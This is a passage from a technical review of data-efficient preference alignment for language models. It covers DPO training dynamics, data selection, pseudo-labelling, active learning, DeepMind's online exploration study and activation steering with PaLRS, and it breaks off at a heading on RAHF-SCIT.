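The AdamW optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, almost regardless of the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, two updates move a weight by about 10⁻⁵ at most. In their study of data selection, Gao and colleagues counted the updates DPO needed to reliably separate the answers in each of 300 test triples by a score gap of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability that the chosen answer wins. The counts ranged from 1 to 948, so a model trained for two updates would probably learn only the easiest distinctions.

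A developer can get more updates from smaller batches or more passes, or make each update larger with a higher learning rate. The best settings for 61,000 triples are therefore unlikely to be the best for 250. Wedgwood and colleagues made only a limited search for good DPO settings, so their scores for DPO on 250 triples may understate how well it can perform.

Too many passes cause overfitting. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained two small models with DPO for up to five passes over 5,000 triples. They then estimated each triple's influence (how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on separate validation triples) and continued training on the most influential third. The average score gap on test triples kept growing, but the test loss fell and then rose.

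Test loss can rise while the average gap grows, because the loss depends on how the gaps are distributed. Suppose two test triples each have a gap of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If more training changes the gaps to 4 and −1, the average gap triples to 1.5, but the average loss rises to 0.67 and the model now ranks one of the triples wrongly. The larger gap can lower the loss on its triple by at most 0.47, because that loss was already small and cannot fall below zero.

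In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) found similar overconfidence in a simpler task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 40 passes over 2,830 labelled examples. It answered 78.7% of held-out questions correctly, but its loss was 0.77, worse than the 0.69 it would have had by giving each answer a 50% probability. With 283,000 examples and eight passes, accuracy was 88.7% and the loss was 0.28. In a second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, DPO had only 65 to 325 triples and added little to SFT.

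DPO can also go wrong on answers that are not in the dataset. Its loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can lower the loss while making both less likely. If the chosen answer's probability falls from 2% to 1% and the rejected one's from 2% to 0.1%, the gap widens, but 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers, and nothing in the dataset shows whether those are any good. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), plain DPO can end up far from the best available model unless the data cover everything the model might learn to write. Variants that penalise uncertain answers need much less coverage.

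Even a single pass over the preference data can be too long. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. When the penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, DPO and two related methods did best after about a quarter of a pass and then got worse. The smallest model got worse soonest.

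The results also depend on the starting model. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, DPO on harmlessness data raised the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's score on a toxicity test from 1.3 to 3.5 (higher is better), but lowered the pretrained version's score from 1.3 to −3.7. Training fewer weights may reduce the risk of such a drop, since Szep and colleagues report that LoRA and similar methods often match or beat full fine-tuning below 100,000 examples.

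### Triples that are too hard for the model

Gao and colleagues found that some triples make DPO worse even when their labels are probably correct. They considered a triple difficult if models trained on other triples had a high loss on it. To measure this, they split the data in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and calculated each model's loss on the other half. They averaged the results over three random splits.

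The experiments used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets. Training on the difficult triples lowered win rates on both datasets. On binarized UltraFeedback, the overall drop across the four models was 9.4%. Easy triples worked about equally well whether they were sorted by difficulty or shuffled, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the decline, which suggests that mislabelling wasn't the main cause. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent it either.

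Larger models could use more of the difficult triples. On a dataset of about 7,000, the best share to train on was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. A reward model scored these tests, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method favours longer answers, so the win rates may overstate the benefit in quality.

The extra weight that DPO gives to wrongly ranked triples could explain part of the harm. Each triple's weight is σ(−gap). Suppose that, partway through training, 200 of 250 triples have a gap of 3 and the other 50 have a gap of −1. Each easy triple then has a weight of 0.05, and each hard one has a weight of 0.73. If their gradients are otherwise the same size, the 50 hard triples supply 79% of the total, so any quirks in them dominate the update.

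Other researchers disagree about which triples are harmful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that triples with a small score gap are more valuable because they produce stronger gradients. *DA-DPO* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, attributes overfitting to optimising too heavily on easy examples.

The results may conflict partly because the studies define difficulty differently. A gap near zero means the model is undecided, while the triples with the highest losses in Gao and colleagues' ranking are ones the model gets clearly wrong. Consistent with this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that triples with medium influence helped most, those with low influence were often noisy or ambiguous, and those with high influence led to overfitting. They also found that the same triple could help one model and harm another.

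None of these results shows how to find harmful triples in a set of 250. Gao and colleagues' method would have to measure difficulty using models trained on only 125 triples each.

### Telling the failures apart

Each problem shows up differently in the training logs. A DPO model or reward model that has learned nothing has a loss of about 0.69.

| Problem | On the training triples | On new triples or prompts | Likely remedy |
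|---|---|---|---|
| Too few updates | Loss stays near 0.69 | Loss stays near 0.69 | More passes, smaller batches or a higher learning rate |
| Overfitting | Loss approaches zero | Loss falls, then rises | Stop earlier |
| Too little information | Loss falls | Accuracy stays near 50%, however long the training | More triples |
| Over-optimisation | Reward-model score or DPO score gap keeps rising | Judges rate the answers lower | Stay closer to the starting model |
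| Triples too hard | Loss stays high on the same triples in repeated runs | Judges rate the answers lower when training includes these triples | Leave them out |

A developer with only 250 triples will find it hard to measure how well a model performs on new ones. If the developer sets aside 50 for testing, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a model that scores 60% may be doing no better than chance. Cross-validation reduces the standard error to about 3 points by using all 250 triples for testing. The developer divides them into five groups and trains five models, each on four of the groups, then tests each model on the group it didn't train on. Five single-pass DPO runs for an 8-billion-parameter model take about 35 minutes on one A100, under the assumptions used earlier.

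A developer also needs people or a judge model to compare new answers from the DPO model and the starting model, because even an accurate estimate of how well the DPO model ranks answers is not enough to judge the answers it writes. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs and the quality of the summaries it wrote. The loss predicted summary quality no better.

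### Does RLHF need fewer triples than DPO?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, argue that a reward model can need far fewer triples than DPO because it learns a simpler function. A reward model scores finished answers, while a DPO model chooses each word, so it has to learn how good the rest of the answer is likely to be after that word.

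Suppose that an answer has two words and earns one point if the second is "thanks". The first word earns nothing. After "Yes", the starting model writes "thanks" 90% of the time, and after "Well" only 10%. A reward model needs to learn only that "thanks" is worth a point. The ideal DPO model must also favour "Yes" as the first word, because "thanks" is more likely to follow it. With β = 1, the odds of "Yes" over "Well" should rise by a factor of

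$$\frac{0.9e + 0.1}{0.1e + 0.9} \approx 2.2$$

Each of the other possible first words needs its own adjustment, which depends on the starting model's tendencies. A simple preference can therefore require a complicated change to the model.

Shi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-word answers. They describe the first word by d features, of which only k affect the reward, and measure the average squared error in the estimated score gaps. Ignoring constants, a reward model's error with n triples can shrink as (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 69, compared with 1,000 for d, so DPO's error is about 14 times as large.

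The proof makes several strong assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and scores are linear in the features.
- The learner already knows how to score the second word.
- The reward model uses a training method that looks for a small set of relevant features. The version that gives the rate above is hard to compute, and the practical version has an error that shrinks only as √((k log d)/n).
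- The lower limit on DPO's error holds only when n is at least about d². With 1,000 features, that is roughly a million triples.

Because of the last condition, the theorem establishes a gap at N = 250 only if there are very few features. The gap also depends on modelling the answer word by word. In a simpler linear model that treats each answer as a single choice, RLHF and DPO need the same number of triples.

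Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 triples about helpfulness or safety. As the number of triples fell, a separate reward model captured the preferences better than the implicit scores of a DPO model trained on the same data. This supports the theory in a more realistic setting, but it tests only how well the models rank answers, not the quality of generated answers. With a few hundred triples, a reward model could rank answers better than DPO and still be too inaccurate to optimise against.

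### What more data would add

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues reported that RLHF gains little from much more data. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off, even though its reward-model scores kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

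The plateau Hou and colleagues found applies to prompts for the reinforcement-learning stage, which need no preference labels. More data for the reward model still helped. They trained reward models on up to 11,000 maths questions, with 5 to 40 solutions each, and used the models for best-of-n sampling. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. If the same holds for preferences, someone who can collect 250 comparisons should spread them over many prompts.

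The newer measurements by Aouad and colleagues also show that scores keep improving with more preference data, but each additional comparison adds less. On their fitted curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the peak score about 23% more than going from 30,000 to 300,000 does, and it requires one-fiftieth as many new labels.

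## Using more compute to need fewer labels

Under the assumptions used earlier, DPO on one triple takes about two seconds on an A100, while an annotator may need several minutes to decide which answer is better. When people supply the labels, using more compute can therefore make sense if it reduces the number of labels needed. Researchers describe three techniques as data-efficient, but one of them doesn't reduce that number.

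| Technique | What developers do | Labels needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Train on the most useful part of a labelled dataset | The same | Less training, but every triple needs a score |
| Pseudo-labelling | Collect a small set of labels and let a model label the rest | Fewer | More |
| Active learning | Choose which pairs of answers to show to people | Fewer | More |

### Data selection: less training on the same labels

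Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained models on 10% of UltraFeedback and got better results than with the full dataset. Their method, BeeS, keeps triples in which the chosen answer is clearly better, and measures this in two ways. A published reward model with 8 billion parameters scores both answers. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained with DPO on 2,000 random triples, supplies a second score gap. BeeS converts each gap into a probability that the label is right, then combines the two:

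$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A triple with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 gets a combined probability of 0.84, while one with 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69. The formula therefore favours triples where both measures agree. This matters because the two gaps were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback.

Deng and colleagues argue that labelling errors pull a model's learned scores towards zero, and that triples with a wide gap are less likely to have the wrong label. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B:

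| Training data | From the SFT model | From the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| 6,000 random triples | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| 6,000 triples chosen by BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% |
| Full UltraFeedback | 17.3% | 28.6% |

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports success with nearly the opposite rule. It keeps the 10% of triples with the lowest DPO score gaps, including negative ones, where the scoring model prefers the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, training on this subset matched training on the full dataset, with a length-controlled win rate of 18.4%. But a random 10% raised the win rate from 2.6% to 17.5%, so almost any subset gave most of the benefit. Across four datasets, the rule beat random selection by 0.9 to 1.3 points. BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points in the four comparisons on Llama 3 8B, so the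 evidence for choosing wide gaps is stronger.

The two studies still conflict on negative gaps. When Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the 2,000 UltraFeedback triples with the most negative DPO gaps, it won 37% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval, against 83% with random triples. The choice of scoring model may partly explain the conflict. Deng and colleagues' small scoring model was trained on the same dataset, so a negative gap may have indicated a label that contradicted the others. The difficulty-based study used a published model trained on other preference data.

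Zhang and colleagues found that a triple's value depends on the model being trained. They keep triples in the middle range on two measures: the DPO score gap, and the difference in loss between the current model and one trained on validation data. After training on the 64% of triples they kept, Llama 3.1 8B beat its SFT version in 87% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The win rate was 78% with all the triples and 61% with only the discarded ones.

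Selection saves less compute than the size of the subset suggests, because a model has to process every triple first. The difficulty-based method takes four forward passes per triple, or 16,000P. Training on a tenth of the data adds an average of 3,200P per original triple. The total is 19,200P, 40% less than the 32,000P for one DPO pass over all the data. Measured time fell by a similar 34%, from 126 minutes to 83.

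Zhang and colleagues' procedure probably saves no compute. It trains on the full training set once before selecting, trains another model on a validation set a quarter of that size, and then makes two passes over the selected 64%. That is about 2.5 passes over the full set, not counting scoring, compared with two for ordinary training of the same length. Their two measures are still much faster to calculate than each triple's exact influence. The exact calculation took about 10 hours for 5,000 triples on a 1-billion-parameter model, while their measures took 5 minutes.

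None of these methods reduces the number of labels needed, because each can calculate a gap only after people have chosen an answer. BeeS also relies on a reward model trained on other preference data. Its results therefore don't show that 6,000 labels are enough to match 61,000. A developer with 250 triples who kept 10% would have only 25 left.

### Pseudo-labelling: a model extends a small set of labels

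Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, started with 2,000 labelled triples from UltraFeedback and had the model label the rest of its training data. Their method, SPA, has four steps:

1. Train an SFT model with DPO on the 2,000 triples, in three passes.
2. Have the trained model write two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts. Mark as chosen the answer with the higher DPO score, meaning the one whose probability has risen more relative to the SFT model.
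3. Train on these new triples with DPO, giving a softer label to the 10% on which the model is least confident.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 20,000 new prompts and then with 30,000.

The new labels add no information about what people prefer, but they can still help because the model applies what it learned from the first 2,000 triples to many more prompts and to answers it would write itself.

With Mistral 7B, SPA reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.4% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the 2,000 triples alone reached 9.0%, and Zephyr β, trained on all of UltraFeedback, reached 11.8%. Smaller and larger sets of initial labels gave these results:

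| Labelled triples | DPO on these triples | SPA after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| About 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| About 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

The SFT model scored 7.6%, so DPO on 500 triples barely changed the score. SPA added 2.8 points with 500 labels and 8.6 points with 2,000, so the number of initial labels still mattered a great deal. Scores also varied with the sample, from 13.8% to 16.4% across three random draws of 2,000 triples.

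Some of SPA's improvement comes from longer responses. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SPA had a raw win rate of 34.8%, compared with 25.4% for DPO on the same 2,000 triples, but its length-controlled win rate was only 25.0%, compared with 24.2% for DPO. SPA can also achieve some improvement without preference labels from the user. When Kim and colleagues ran it on an instruction-tuned Mistral model with no initial triples, the model's length-controlled win rate rose from 10.1% to 11.6%.

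SPA replaces about 59,000 labels with compute. For each new triple, the model generates two answers (8,000P), the SFT model computes their probabilities (8,000P), and DPO trains on the result (32,000P). Doing this for 58,000 triples, plus the initial training, takes at least 1.5 times the compute of one DPO pass over all 61,000 labelled triples.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers instead of generating new ones. Its method, SSPO, combined 611 labelled UltraFeedback triples with 20,786 single answers from UltraChat, a collection of AI-written conversations. SSPO scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the model. It uses the labelled triples to estimate the score distributions of chosen and rejected answers, then sets the threshold that would misclassify the fewest. Unlabelled answers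 that score above the threshold are treated as chosen, and those below it as rejected.

Early in training, these pseudo-labels are unreliable, and training on wrong ones can make the model more confident in its mistakes. SSPO therefore starts with all the weight on the labelled triples and gradually shifts it to the pseudo-labelled answers. The weight on the labelled triples can fall as low as their share of the data, about 3% here.

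On Mistral 7B Instruct, SSPO with 611 labels reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%. DPO reached 17.0% with the same labels and 18.0% with ten times as many. The advantage was much smaller on Llama 3 8B, where SSPO scored about 15% and two other methods scored 14.4% and 14.9%. All three scores are below the 21% to 23% that Kim and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured for Llama 3 8B Instruct before training it further. Either the additional training made the model worse or the evaluations differed, so the Llama result is weak evidence for SSPO either way. MT-Bench scores hardly differed between SSPO and DPO on either model.

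The gain on Mistral may also come partly from imitating good answers. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the SSPO model's answer to a question about sewing on a button followed the format of UltraChat's answer to a similar question, with a list of materials and numbered steps. Ordinary SFT on UltraChat could teach the same format without any preference labels.

Lee and colleagues found similar evidence in a small experiment. They trained GPT-2 to prefer the shortest of ten words to the longest, using 10 labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled examples. SSPO was right 84% of the time and DPO 74%. When they reversed half the labels, which left almost no information in them, SSPO was still right 76% of the time, so much of its accuracy must have come from something other than the labels.

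Pseudo-labelling should work best for preferences that a model has largely learned already, such as favouring clear and complete answers. UltraFeedback's labels mostly reward these qualities. Neither study tested rare preferences or ones that conflict with the model's usual behaviour, where the model's own labels would more likely be wrong.

### Active learning: choosing what to ask

In active learning, people still provide every label, but they label only the most informative pairs. In *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), each round starts with 1,000 prompts. The model writes three answers to each, which makes 3,000 possible pairs. The method picks 50 pairs for labelling, trains the model on the results with DPO, and starts again with the updated model.

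To choose the 50 pairs, ActiveDPO calculates how training on each pair would push the model's weights, and looks for directions that earlier pairs have not covered:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\varphi^{\top} V^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad \varphi = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the DPO score, $\nabla$ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and $V$ is the sum of $\varphi\varphi^{\top}$ over the pairs already selected. Suppose there are only two directions, and ten earlier pairs pointed along the first and one along the second. A new pair along the first direction scores $\sqrt{1/10}$, or 0.32, and one along the second scores 1, so ActiveDPO would select the second pair for labelling. To keep the calculation manageable, Lin and colleagues use gradients for LoRA's added matrices only and compress each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scale the gradients to the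 same magnitude, because longer answers tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short answers.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of labels, it generally led to higher rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods. One of those methods, APLP, did worse than random selection on Llama 2, so a poor rule for choosing questions can waste labels. Lin and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter less for larger models and very noisy data. They used the same reward model to replace human annotators and to grade the final answers, so the gains may not fully carry over to human preferences.

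The extra compute is several times what training takes, but it costs much less than human labeling. Writing an answer takes 4,000P, and calculating its LoRA gradient takes another 8,000P. For 3,000 answers and 50 labels, that is 720,000P per label, compared with 96,000P for four passes of DPO with LoRA. For an 8-billion-parameter model, choosing each question would take about 46 seconds on an A100, or under three cents at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. A human preference costs a dollar or more by one of the estimates given earlier.

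### A tenfold saving in Efficient Exploration at Scale

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the performance of RLHF with 200,000. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and prompts on many topics, including writing, coding, maths and science.

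This experiment used simulated raters. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored both answers. The simulator then picked one at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry formula.

The comparison method, offline RLHF, collects all its labels on the SFT model's answers before the language model starts to improve. The reward model therefore becomes less reliable as the language model's answers change. Asghari and colleagues changed this procedure in three ways.

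*Online updates.* Both models are updated after every 64 labels, so each new comparison uses answers from the current model. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers, and the simulator compares two of them. The reward model learns from the choice. The language model then learns from the two compared answers and from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. It also writes 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts and learns from the two best and two worst, as scored by the reward model alone. This last step resembles pseudo-labelling because it needs no new labels.

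Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, as in DPO. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method with a reward model.

*The affirmative nudge.* Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the language model's update, which is proportional to

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

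Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that answer $y$ beats the other answer in the pair, and $\epsilon$ is the nudge, a small positive number. If $p$ is 0.8 for the better answer and 0.2 for the worse one, the update without the nudge raises the better answer and lowers the worse one, each with a strength of 0.3. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, the strength is 0.35 for the better answer and 0.25 for the worse one. A separate penalty keeps the model close to a running average of its recent weights.

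The paper shows that the nudge works but gives little explanation. One plausible reason is that it counteracts the problem described earlier for DPO, in which both answers become less likely and probability moves to answers nobody has judged. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model also avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

*Choosing the most informative pair.* Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. To choose one, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately estimates an answer's score. Each combines a fixed random network with a trained one. The random parts differ, so the estimates tend to differ until training on labels brings them closer. For each pair, the method calculates the 100 predicted probabilities that the first answer wins. It sends the rater the pair whose probabilities have the largest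 variance.

The networks can rate two answers as about equally good without disagreeing. If all 100 networks put the probability at 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is also 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

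Selecting pairs by the uncertainty of their comparison also avoids a problem that Li and Yan (2025) identify in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Some earlier methods favour answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a baseline answer, but then compare two such answers with each other, which gives little information about whether either is better than the baseline. Li and Yan prove that, in the worst case, a method of this kind can keep requesting unhelpful comparisons for an exponentially long time.

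Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF on 1 billion, a 1,000-fold reduction. They fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants, and extrapolated from it. For offline RLHF, they extrapolated to 5,000 times the largest dataset tested, so a small error in $b$ could greatly change the result.

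The tenfold saving was measured, but it depends on the simulator. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final answers, so the language model could score better by exploiting quirks in its judgments. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the trained reward model assumes. People follow the formula less closely and are less consistent with each other. Real raters would also have to supply labels as training proceeds. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels require about 313 rounds, and each must finish before the next can begin.

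### Compute per label in the DeepMind experiment

Asghari and colleagues don't report how much compute their method uses, so the following estimate combines their sample counts with the 2P and 6P rules, again assuming prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each. It leaves out the 100 small networks, which run only once per answer.

| Step, per label | Offline RLHF | Online, with chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
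| Write answers to the labelled prompt | 8,000P (2 answers) | 64,000P (16 answers) |
| Score them to choose a pair | none | 64,000P |
| Train the reward model on the label | 24,000P | 24,000P |
| Score the answers again with the updated reward model | none | 64,000P |
| Write more answers for training the language model | 8,000P (2 answers) | 64,000P (16 answers) |
| Score these answers | 8,000P | 64,000P |
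| Update the language model | 24,000P (2 answers) | 96,000P (8 answers) |
| Compute the penalty for moving away from recent weights | 8,000P | 32,000P |
| Total | 80,000P | 472,000P |

By this count, the online method uses 5.9 times as much compute per label as offline RLHF. The ratio falls to about 4.4 if the software reads each prompt once and reuses the result when it writes and scores several answers. Because the method uses about five times the compute per label but needs only a tenth of the labels, its total compute for the same quality is roughly half that of offline RLHF (44% to 59%).

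For the 9-billion-parameter model, the table's figures give about 190 A100-hours for the online method with 20,000 labels and 320 for offline RLHF with 200,000. The true difference could be smaller, because the online method spends more of its compute on writing answers, which often uses a GPU less efficiently. Different text lengths would change the totals more than the ratio. The estimate leaves out the simulator and the trial runs that Asghari and colleagues used to find good settings for each method.

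If people do the labelling, the saving in labels is worth far more than the saving in compute. At a dollar per label, 180,000 fewer labels would save $180,000, while 130 fewer A100-hours at $2 an hour would save $260. AI judgments cost less than a cent each, so with them the saving on labels would be less than $1,800, and a developer might reasonably prefer the simpler offline method.

The experiment is less informative for someone with only a few hundred labels. At 64 labels per update, 250 labels are enough for about four updates to the reward model, and the networks that measure uncertainty would have little data to learn from. Asghari and colleagues also project that the advantage over offline RLHF grows with the number of labels, which suggests that it would be much smaller than tenfold with 250.

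## Alignment from activation differences: dense directions and RAHF

The simplest form of activation steering needs no training. It averages the differences in activations between chosen and rejected answers and adds that average to the model's activations during generation. RAHF-SCIT instead trains small adapters to reproduce the differences.

### From activations to a direction

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, so the list accumulates information about the token and the text before it. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and they call its contents at one token and one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. Adding numbers to an activation partway through the layers therefore changes what the model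 writes.

An activation is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and many properties of text, such as toxicity, correspond roughly to directions in that space. If chosen answers tend to lie in a particular direction from rejected ones, the mean difference points that way:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a fixed layer and token position. Difference-in-means steering replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the steering strength.

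Suppose that an activation has only three numbers. The first two vary with topic and wording, and the third is higher for polite text.

| Triple | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1, 3) | (4, 2, 1) | (1, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 4, 2) | (−1, 3, 0) | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (0, −3, 4) | (0, −3, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Mean | | | (0, 0, 2) |

The incidental differences cancel, leaving the shared one. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, a new activation of (3, 3, 1) becomes (3, 3, 2), which represents more politeness but the same topic.

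Representation engineering (RepE), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a broader set of techniques for reading and changing concepts in activations. It often finds the direction with principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a mean. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, give the PCA version as

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big|\langle v,\ h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\rangle\big|^2$$

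This is the direction along which the differences are largest, whatever their sign. In the example, it is also the politeness direction. If the incidental differences were three times as large, at (3, −3) and (−3, 3), the mean would still be (0, 0, 2), but PCA would pick the direction of the incidental differences, because it squares them and so they don't cancel.

### Why a mean needs few examples, and what it leaves out

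Each triple's difference has a part that all triples share and a part peculiar to that triple. Averaging N triples shrinks the peculiar part by a factor of √N if it varies independently from one triple to the next. Suppose that it is five times as long as the shared part. The cosine similarity between the measured direction and the true one (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is then about

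$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 25/N}}$$

That gives 0.20 for a single triple, 0.89 for 100, 0.95 for 250 and 0.99 for 1,000. The other 60,000 triples in UltraFeedback could hardly improve the direction. DPO can keep learning from them because it has billions of weights to represent finer distinctions.

The mean activation difference takes little data to estimate because it is a single vector that applies the same shift to every prompt. If people want longer answers to half of their questions and shorter answers to the other half, the differences in length cancel and the vector doesn't adjust length.

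Even a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible adapter, is more flexible. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a 2026 study of image-generation models, describes this adapter as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. It adds a fixed direction $b$ multiplied by $a^{\top}z$, where $z$ is the layer's input. Training can find an $a$ that makes this multiplier positive for some prompts and negative for others.

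### PaLRS: a vector from 100 triples

La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, applied difference-in-means to preference data. Their method, PaLRS, works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random triples from a dataset about maths or coding.
2. Run the model over each chosen and rejected answer, without the question. Record activations in layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, at the template tokens that follow the text. By these tokens the model has read everything and is about to write.
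3. Calculate the mean difference for every combination of layer and token position.
4. Keep the difference that points most strongly in the direction of the average chosen activation, and rescale it to the same length as that average.
5. During generation, add $\alpha$ times this vector to the activation of every token at the selected layer.

After the rescaling, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 means a shift one-fifth as long as the average chosen activation. The best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and the best layers were 72% to 88% of the way through the model.

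La Cava and Tagarelli tested the vectors on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They trained the same models with DPO and SimPO on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 triples and used the best result for each.

| Model | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: best of DPO and SimPO | GSM8K: PaLRS | HumanEval: start | HumanEval: best of DPO and SimPO | HumanEval: PaLRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
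| Llama 3 1B | 34% | 41% | 41% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3 3B | 62% | 62% | 70% | 60% | 61% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 75% | 82% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 41% | 53% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 75% | 75% | 77% | 52% | 55% | 60% |

*The DPO and SimPO scores are approximate, worked out from PaLRS's reported percentage lead. Source: La Cava and Tagarelli.*

PaLRS took about 25 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the maths test, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. By the FLOP count used earlier, PaLRS needs 4,000P per triple, one-eighth of DPO's 32,000P, because the model only reads two answers of 1,000 tokens. The rest of the 98-fold difference in time presumably comes from DPO's repeated passes, larger training sets and memory overheads. Steering then requires 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible beside the 16 billion operations the model already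 performs.

The quality comparison is less convincing because DPO was trained very little. Its runs made only about 10 updates with 100 triples, 16 with 1,000 and 40 with 10,000, and roughly half of them came during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising. At the learning rates used, a weight could move by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at most. On GSM8K, even the better of DPO and SimPO did not improve three of the five models. The results show that PaLRS improved the starting models, but provide little evidence of how it compares with well-tuned training.

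PaLRS also depends on a search that isn't counted in its 25 seconds. La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to find the best settings for each model and task, including the random seed that determined which 100 triples to use. A developer with only 100 triples can't draw a better sample. Searching can also make a method look better than it is if the same test questions are used to pick the settings and to report the score. Suppose each score has an independent random error of 2 points, close to the average error of the shortened benchmarks in this study. The best of 50 useless vectors would then appear to gain about 4.5 points. For comparison, the gains in the table range from 2 to 10 points.

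Both benchmarks test skill rather than human preference. In one example, Mia is 40 and 16 years younger than Emma, and the question asks for their average age. The unsteered 1-billion-parameter Llama used 16 as Emma's age and answered 28. The steered model correctly calculated Emma's age as 56 and the average as 48. But a vector that improves arithmetic may not improve a travel blog post, which people judge by tone, detail and structure. La Cava and Tagarelli did not test open-ended writing.

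### RAHF-SCIT: training adapters to reproduce the difference

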